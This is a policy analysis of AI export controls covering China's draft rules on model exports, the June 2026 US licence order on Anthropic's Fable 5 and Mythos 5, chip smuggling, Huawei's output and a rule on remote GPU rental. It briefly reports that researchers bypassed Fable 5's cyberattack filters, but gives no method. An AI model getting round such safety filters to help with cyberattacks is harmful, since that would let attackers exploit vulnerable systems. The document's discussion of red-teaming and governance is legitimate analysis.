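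For now, companies only have to register. The form asks for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, which are hard to give for a file that anyone can download for free. Still, Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and could proceed with open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about this, but Token Runner found that MiniMax had told the Hong Kong stock exchange much the same about some of its models.

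Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, is the strongest Chinese open-weight model so far and a better test of whether the draft restrains anyone. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 19 days after the registration requirement began. Moonshot presumably had to register first, but whether or not it did, the requirement did not prevent the release.

An automatic licence would not permit exports of technology that the draft bans outright, so nobody could lawfully publish a new model trained on core data. The draft also bans exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. It is unclear how far these entries reach. They may cover only specialised hacking tools, but general-purpose models can now do much of the same work (GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox). If officials read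 the entries broadly, they could block the release of any open-weight model that is good at hacking.

They could also make the licences less automatic. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in July officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argued that the government was committed both to open models and to control, and had not decided how to balance them. The draft mostly postpones that decision. But once developers have to report every major release, officials can ask a developer to delay one without writing a new rule.

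### Using a model and holding its weights

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that the test for a technology export is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. A Chinese company would therefore need no licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface, or to put lightweight versions on their devices. It would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's own servers, though it might get one automatically for a cloud that it owns and runs abroad.

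Rong's example is ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Its developer, Baidu, could keep selling a foreign bank access to the model but would need permission to hand over the weights.

Drawing the line here makes sense if the main worry is losing control of the model. A company that hosts a model can see how customers use it, close an account or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of these things once a customer has the weights. The line makes much less sense if the aim is to deny foreigners the capability, because a customer with an account already has most of it and can try to distil the rest. The Commerce Department took the opposite approach in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreigners' access to two hosted Anthropic models.

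Yuyuan Tantian presents the Chinese draft's thresholds as objective numbers that apply to everyone, unlike the Diffusion Rule, which treated countries differently according to how far the United States trusted them. The contrast is mostly fair, but the destination still matters under the draft, since the same article says that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier treatment for some exports.

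### Fixed numbers and rankings

The two fixed numbers in the Chinese draft cover rather different models. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token, a word or part of a word, of training text. Most very large models, including Kimi K3, use only some of their parameters on any one token. Imagine a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time. To reach 10^26 FLOP, its developer would have to train it on

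10^26 / (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens

or about 330 trillion. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion. If the same model used all its parameters all the time, about 8 trillion tokens would be enough. The size limit therefore covers many Chinese models that come nowhere near the compute limit.

A size limit is easy to check, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but it is also easy to avoid. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and a company that wanted to stay under the limit could build its next model with 1.9 trillion.

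Both numbers are fixed, so the government will have to keep revising them as the technology improves, just as the United States did with its computer thresholds. The Chinese ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are outdated, but gave no timetable.

A ranking can change which models need a licence without anyone editing the catalogue. According to Token Runner, a note in the draft's annex defines the top ten by mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. If a model below both fixed limits ranked eighth in March and five better models came out by September, it would rank thirteenth, and its developer could export it without a licence. Unless its developer had published it, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need a licence even if it ranked fortieth, because meeting any one test is enough.

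Rankings are also a difficult basis for export controls. An exporter can't find a model's rank on a data sheet, and the rank may change between signing a contract and delivering the weights. Leaderboards disagree, and some list several versions of the same model separately, which can push other companies' models out of the top ten. A developer can keep a private model off the leaderboards. Public evaluations tend to make open-weight models look better than they are, so the draft may cover some Chinese models that a stricter evaluation would rank lower.

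The more basic objection is that a rank measures neither danger nor availability. The top ten will always contain ten models, whether or not they are dangerous, so the test could cover a harmless model in eighth place and miss one in fifteenth place that can help someone attack a power grid. The test also doesn't account for what foreigners can get elsewhere, so a closed Chinese model in ninth place would need a licence even if the eight models above it were all free to download.

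The American condition was better designed in this respect. BIS tied the control to what a buyer could get without a licence by comparing a closed model with the strongest open-weight one. BIS would have had to choose how to measure a model's power, and every exporter would have argued for the benchmark that made open-weight models look strongest. A company could also have released a strong open-weight model partly to free its closed models from the control, although giving away such a model would be expensive compared with the paperwork it avoided. Even so, such a condition seems the most promising way to keep foreign availability from making a list obsolete, provided that officials measure ability and not compute.

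### Controls that apply before release

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A control on the weights themselves would therefore have to apply before release.

Until then, only the developer holds the weights, and it knows which data centres store them and which employees can access them. A government can require a licence before the developer sells the weights, sends them to a foreign subsidiary or installs them on a customer's servers. It can also require good security against theft.

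Governments can act even earlier by controlling what a developer needs to build a model, such as chips or, for a developer copying another model, that model's outputs. These controls don't depend on whether the developer intends to publish the model.

A government can apply such controls only to companies within its reach. The United States could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but it cannot control when Z.ai or Moonshot publishes. If Chinese companies go on releasing models a few months behind the best closed ones, an American rule against publication would delay open access to comparable models by at most those few months. It would also leave users who want open weights with mostly Chinese models. Such a rule makes more sense when the leading developers are all in countries that agree on it, or when a few months are enough to fix the software that a new model can attack.

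### Free-speech limits on licensing publication

The American government would have more legal trouble requiring a licence to publish weights than requiring one to sell them. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code ended without a lasting ruling on whether requiring a licence to publish is an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

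The case for treating weights as speech is weaker than it was for source code, because nobody can read weights. But researchers study them to learn how models work, and developers make many choices about what a model will and won't output. Courts may not have to decide whether weights are speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. A judge could treat weights the same way.

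Publication doesn't always end an export control under American law. Since 2020, the rules have covered files posted online that are ready to use in a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. BIS could in principle write a similar rule for some published model weights.

The procedure would matter as much as the classification. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and justify any refusal in court, and that the courts must review the refusal promptly. Export licensing under the 2018 Act involves little judicial review, so a licensing requirement for publishing weights would be much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if Congress added deadlines and a right to go to court. A short deadline would give officials less time to find out what a model can do before deciding.

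A duty to notify the government restrains speech much less than a licence does. The United States settled on notification for publicly available encryption source code in 2000, and China's temporary registration of open releases is fairly similar. Notice of a release gives officials some time to test the model and warn the people whose software it could be used to attack, but they would still have to persuade the developer to delay the release.

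## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, thirteen months after the Commerce Department abandoned entry 4E091, the United States used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the restriction without a list entry, in a letter to one company, Anthropic, which then needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that other models already offered the same ability. This was in effect a foreign-availability argument, although Anthropic made it in blog posts and the first rival it named was American.

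### From launch to lifting

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with heavy safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

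Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public comment. The requirement applied worldwide and to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. Under the rule he cited, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement was close to a ban. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours of receiving the letter.

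On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). He also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after he withdrew the whole requirement.

Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic also announced that government testers will get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

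The order therefore worked partly as a bargaining tool, as the encryption controls had in the 1990s. Such pressure works regardless of what rivals offer. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to show the government new models voluntarily before release. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, warned at a House hearing in July that BIS can restrict a model if its developer doesn't take part.

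### The government's case

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not detail the concern, and the government had described its evidence only verbally.

According to the summary in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, Tom's Hardware reported. A senior White House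 official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Kessler told the House hearing that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, which does these assessments for the Commerce Department.

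None of these accounts compares Fable 5 with other models. But officials could have based a good argument on Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. Anthropic says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with a set of filters added. If someone has got past the filters at one point, it is reasonable to worry that the rest can be bypassed too, especially in the first day or two.

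There were also reasons to distrust the government's motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

### What Anthropic's comparison covered

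On 12 June Anthropic said that the ability shown in the report was widely available from other models, naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 30 June it had tested several models. GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

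This is decent evidence about what the report showed, but the order covered the models themselves, and Anthropic itself said nothing else was comparable to Mythos 5. Anthropic's argument holds for Fable 5 only if the bypass gave access to little more than the report showed. Most of the disagreement was about how well the safeguards worked.

One experiment could have largely settled this. Testers would give, say, 100 attack tasks of varying difficulty to Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, and Fable 5 with the bypass, allowing each model the same number of attempts. Suppose Mythos 5 solved 60 and the best rival solved 40. If Fable 5 with the bypass solved 41, an attacker would gain almost nothing by using it instead of the rival. If it solved 58, the government would have been right to worry, even if all the flaws in Amazon's report were trivial.

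The two sides' accounts also differed on whether those flaws were already known, which somebody could have checked quickly. Anthropic said they were minor and already known. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports of a concern about finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attacks on them. A known flaw may appear in a model's training data, so finding one is weak evidence that the model can find new ones.

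CAISI was well placed to run the experiment. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's case, but Anthropic is the source of the finding, which doesn't compare Fable 5 with its rivals. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for that comparison in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same or a similar capability, and whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

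Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score every bypass on four criteria. One of them, "capability gain", is close to an availability test, because a bypass scores low if existing tools from any country, including weaker models, can already do what the bypass makes possible.

### GPT-5.5 as a source, and the limits of Part 768

For a formal American assessment of foreign availability, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768* requires a source outside American jurisdiction. Kimi K2.7 would count, but GPT-5.5 would not because OpenAI is an American company. Anthropic's argument of 30 June was therefore much stronger under this test than its argument of 12 June.

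The rule makes sense if the government is also willing to control the American rival, but in June it was only partly willing. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released a new model to only a small group of partners, but foreigners could still use GPT-5.5. A foreign hacker who had lost Fable 5 could replace it with GPT-5.5 as well as with an equally capable Chinese model. Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 was therefore a fair criticism of the order, even though it would have failed as a foreign-availability claim.

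It is doubtful that anyone could have made such a claim against the letter. Part 768 neither mentions "is informed" letters nor excludes them. Anyone may request a decontrol assessment for an item under national security controls, and Lutnick cited national security. But a comparable foreign item must have the characteristics that the Commerce Control List specifies, and the list had no entry for these models after the government dropped 4E091. The other route, an assessment of a refused licence, is available only after BIS has refused a licence or announced that it intends to. Part 768 probably doesn't fit orders of this kind, although the 2018 Act requires an availability process for every item controlled under it. Even if a company could have made a claim, the Secretary would have had four months to decide it, and the order lasted 18 days.

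Anthropic could have used the general appeal procedure in Part 756 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations. Anyone directly harmed by a BIS action has 45 days to appeal, and these letters are not among the excluded actions. An appellant could argue that rivals offer the same thing, but no rule obliges BIS to lift a control even if that is true. The order also stays in force during the appeal unless BIS agrees to suspend it. The Under Secretary decides appeals, so he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior.

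Foreign supply should arguably have come up earlier. One of the provisions Lutnick cited, in the United States Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that agencies have jointly identified through the 2018 Act's process, which requires them to consider development abroad. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Unless the agencies had already identified these models, or a category that included them, it is hard to see how the provision applied.

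### Switching a model off and sorting its users

A hosted model is unusually easy to control in one respect, because the developer can cut off every user from its own servers. Enforcement doesn't require searching luggage or tracing resellers.

Lutnick's order required Anthropic to distinguish foreign nationals from other users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where someone is but doesn't show their nationality, so a foreign student in Boston looks like any other customer there. As a result, a control meant for foreign nationals also affected every American user. It affected security teams too, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown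 may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, but with criminal penalties threatened and no grace period, it is hard to name a safer way to comply.

The partial release of 26 June avoided having to check each user's nationality by approving institutions instead of individuals. Lutnick attached a list of institutions whose employees, including foreigners, could use the model. This is manageable for Mythos 5, which had few customers, but would not work for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Identity checks might eventually let a company tell foreign users from Americans, but they would reduce privacy and drive away some customers, and a foreign spy could still use an American's account.

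The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models. Rozenshtein worried that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, saying that such a ban bars most engineers at American labs from using their own models, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

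### Whether access is an export

When a person in France uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the server and only a question and an answer cross the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is an export. The rules treat a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Companies have also relied for years on BIS's view, given in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

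Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because a user can distil the model. The Harvard essay answers that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from the compiled program a computer runs, yet the rules for foreigners inside the country still exempt compiled programs. Commerce could instead treat the model's answers as controlled technology when they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. But it would justify controlling particular answers more easily than the whole model, and Lutnick's letter named the models without identifying any such item.

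A control on the weights alone would have had a much stronger legal basis. But it would have achieved little, because it would have affected foreign employees who handle the weights and no ordinary customers.

The military-intelligence rule Lutnick cited is a poor fit for a different reason. It covers a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

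On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law exempts. The Harvard essay treats the export control rules as having no such exemption, but the emerging-technology provision in Lutnick's letter forbids controls on anything the exemption covers, so the argument may be stronger than the essay suggests. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit began, which left the court much less to decide.

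### The market response

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying people American models drives them to substitutes. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and advertised access without borders; the model's weights became public on 16 June. On 14 June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser do not think these events were a coincidence.

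The order can't have led to the creation of these models, because a model like GLM-5.2 takes too long to train. At most, it affected when the companies launched them and how they advertised them. The timing and advertising show that sellers expected customers to worry about American controls, but not how many customers switched.

They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. But most of that rise must have come before the order, and low prices could explain much of it. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would.

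For people who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, the obvious replacement was another American model. Anthropic's older models and GPT-5.5 were still on sale, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did worse than both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on most tasks in CAISI's tests. The interruption lasted 18 days, so people had little reason to switch immediately to a weaker Chinese model.

The argument is more convincing over several years. Foreign companies could start avoiding American models, as Daimler Chrysler reportedly did with American parts. Suppose a bank in Brazil earns an extra $1 million a year by using the best American model, and a sudden shutdown would cost it $10 million. It should switch if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 10 per cent a year. Before June 2026 it would probably have put the chance near zero. The chance may still be well below 10 per cent. If so, the bank should keep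 the American model and download an open-weight one as a backup, and the backup would hardly show up in OpenRouter's traffic until the next shutdown.

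## AI chips and remote computing

A government that can't hold on to model weights can still try to control the chips that train and run the models. The usual case for doing so comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power has four properties that make it easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models:

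- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that needs a lot of power and cooling.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- It comes from few suppliers. Nvidia designs over 90 per cent of the main type of data-centre AI chip, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, produces.

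They rated computing power high on all four, and a trained model low on the first and third and medium on the second. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports their ratings fairly well for data centres but much less well for individual chips.

### Finding data centres and losing chips

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the centre's size for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers used. They left out one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Blurred fan blades in one image suggested the cooling was running.

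Their estimate was equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard unit. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, partly because they had to infer from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Satellite images also can't show whose models a data centre is running, and Sastry and colleagues warned that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside a factory.

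Single chips are much harder to track. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about eight times Horinger's capacity and a third of all the AI computing power in China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the controls, and the smuggled total is also three times the computing power that China gained from legal H20 imports before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025.

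Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by their probable sales, which gave a median of about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first estimate depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, and the combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

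Two cases make up most of the alleged total. American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

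Customs records support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some buyers make little effort to hide what they acquire. C4ADS (2026), a research group that searched Chinese government records, lists direct acquisition by universities and research institutes among the likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips.

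Nvidia makes roughly six million AI chips a year. Computer makers in the 1990s thought they could track only a few thousand machines, so AI chips are well below the lower bound of controllability. But nobody can copy a smuggled chip, so a company that needs 100,000 chips has to smuggle all of them and then house them in a building that satellites can photograph.

### Renting chips abroad

A chip's owner can refuse to let a Chinese company use it, but may prefer to rent it to one. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals as long as the chip stayed outside China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at an AI conference in Shanghai that July. Graylin concluded that Chinese developers still relied largely on partners abroad to train their best models, using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer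 than the H100. The Chinese developer Moonshot had allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

Nobody has published a count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know the amount unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers. Officials therefore have little idea how much computing power China has, even though they can measure a chip precisely.

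Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones in one respect, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes, whereas a chip that has reached a warehouse in Shenzhen cannot be recovered. The government only has to give the cloud company a reason to close the account. The small number of chip suppliers helps, because a data-centre operator in Malaysia that defies the United States may not be able to buy Nvidia's next chip.

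### Huawei as a foreign source

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. Huawei's leading chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore about

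1/4 × 1/7 = 1/28

of Nvidia's, or a little under 4 per cent. The ratio depends on how one rates the chips. Cottier and Bye count a B300 as 2.5 H100s, which would make it only five times as fast as an Ascend 950 and raise Huawei's share to 5 per cent. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank that is generally hawkish on China, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. None of these figures brings Huawei close.

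The same gap appears in data centres. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

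Chinese developers nevertheless use Huawei's chips. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. If each has half the computing power of an H100, DeepSeek would have 80,000 H100-equivalents there, about as much as Horinger has now. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers advertised their systems as tested with or ready for models from DeepSeek and its rivals. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips. Switching to these chips takes engineering time because developers have to adapt their software.

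If an American exporter filed a foreign-availability claim for Nvidia's H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory, the claim would probably fail on comparable quality, because Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast. Huawei's chips do come from a non-US source and are on sale in China. They might also pass the test of sufficient quantity, since Part 768 counts only military needs, and the Chinese army probably needs far fewer than 1.5 million chips a year.

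That would be the right result for a slightly wrong reason. A buyer can often make up for slow chips by using more of them, as people once did with clusters of PCs, and Huawei's newest system links up to 8,192 chips. But China doesn't have enough chips of any kind for its AI companies, and the formal test hardly measures that shortage.

### The dispute over the H200

The United States agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. Under a rule published in January in the Federal Register (2026), BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to ship chips of this class from the United States to China, and began judging each application separately. It still presumed refusal for shipments from other countries, and for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Malaysia.

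The main argument for the sales is foreign availability. If Nvidia can't sell to China, Chinese companies will buy from Huawei or find chips some other way, and Huawei will have more money and customers to help it improve. Selling a chip one generation behind the best would keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software and leave American companies with the revenue. Critics of the controls add that workarounds tend to be permanent, because a developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's Ascend chips may not switch back when Washington loosens the controls.

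Opponents reply that Huawei can't make enough chips, or good enough ones, to replace what Nvidia would sell. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that unrestricted sales would cut the American advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. It also noted that when supply is tight, H200s for China use memory and manufacturing capacity that could go into Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies.

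Some of this is overstated. The Council also says that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from 2026 would bring Huawei to about four times Nvidia's current output.

But the opponents seem right about the short run. If memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and Chinese companies buy all of them, an H200 adds to China's total rather than replacing an Ascend chip. The supporters' argument is better over five or ten years, when Huawei's revenue and software could matter more, though it assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies become dependent on Nvidia again.

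### How Beijing responded

Beijing was unwilling to let that happen. It had restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales to resume in July 2025. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

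That month Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

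ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says these had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in its third quarter. By 17 November it had stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

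Beijing was reportedly considering limiting H200 purchases to no more than one-fifteenth of the Council's figure of three million. Both sides of the American debate had assumed that China would buy as many as it could. The limits are also good evidence that Huawei's chips are not as good as the H200, because Beijing would otherwise have had little need to protect them from it.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

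BIS restricted rented computing in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the rule. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The requirement also covers someone who already has the chips and later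 starts renting them to such customers.

Suppose two identical data centres in Norway each have 5,000 H200s. One serves Norwegian banks, and the other rents all its chips to a ByteDance subsidiary. Only the second needs a licence under this provision, although none of the chips has been in China. BIS also doesn't have to decide whether remote access is itself an export, the question that made the order against Anthropic legally doubtful. It licenses the movement or transfer of the chips and treats the customer as the reason for requiring a licence.

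Other parts of the rule still depend on location. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule also formally removed entry 4E091, the abandoned control on model weights.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should work well against operators that want more Nvidia chips, but poorly against those that already have enough.

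The rule depends heavily on knowing who the customer is. It demands "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A Chinese developer could still rent computing power through a company in Dubai that appears to have other owners. Smugglers already use front companies to buy chips, and renting through one is easier because no chips have to cross a border.

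### How much computing the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a rating of just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. BIS adds up the computing power that a data centre, or a group of data centres linked to work as one, provides to all such customers.

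Suppose a Chinese developer rents 760 H200s and gets 400 trillion useful operations a second from each. Training a model like Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, would then take

5.8 × 10^24 / (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 × 10^7 seconds

or about seven months. A developer that wants to compete with the best closed models can't wait that long for each attempt, and it also needs chips for experiments. The threshold would therefore hurt a leading developer badly, but it leaves room for a patient one to train a model that was near the open-weight frontier in January 2026. As developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing, 760 chips will go further.

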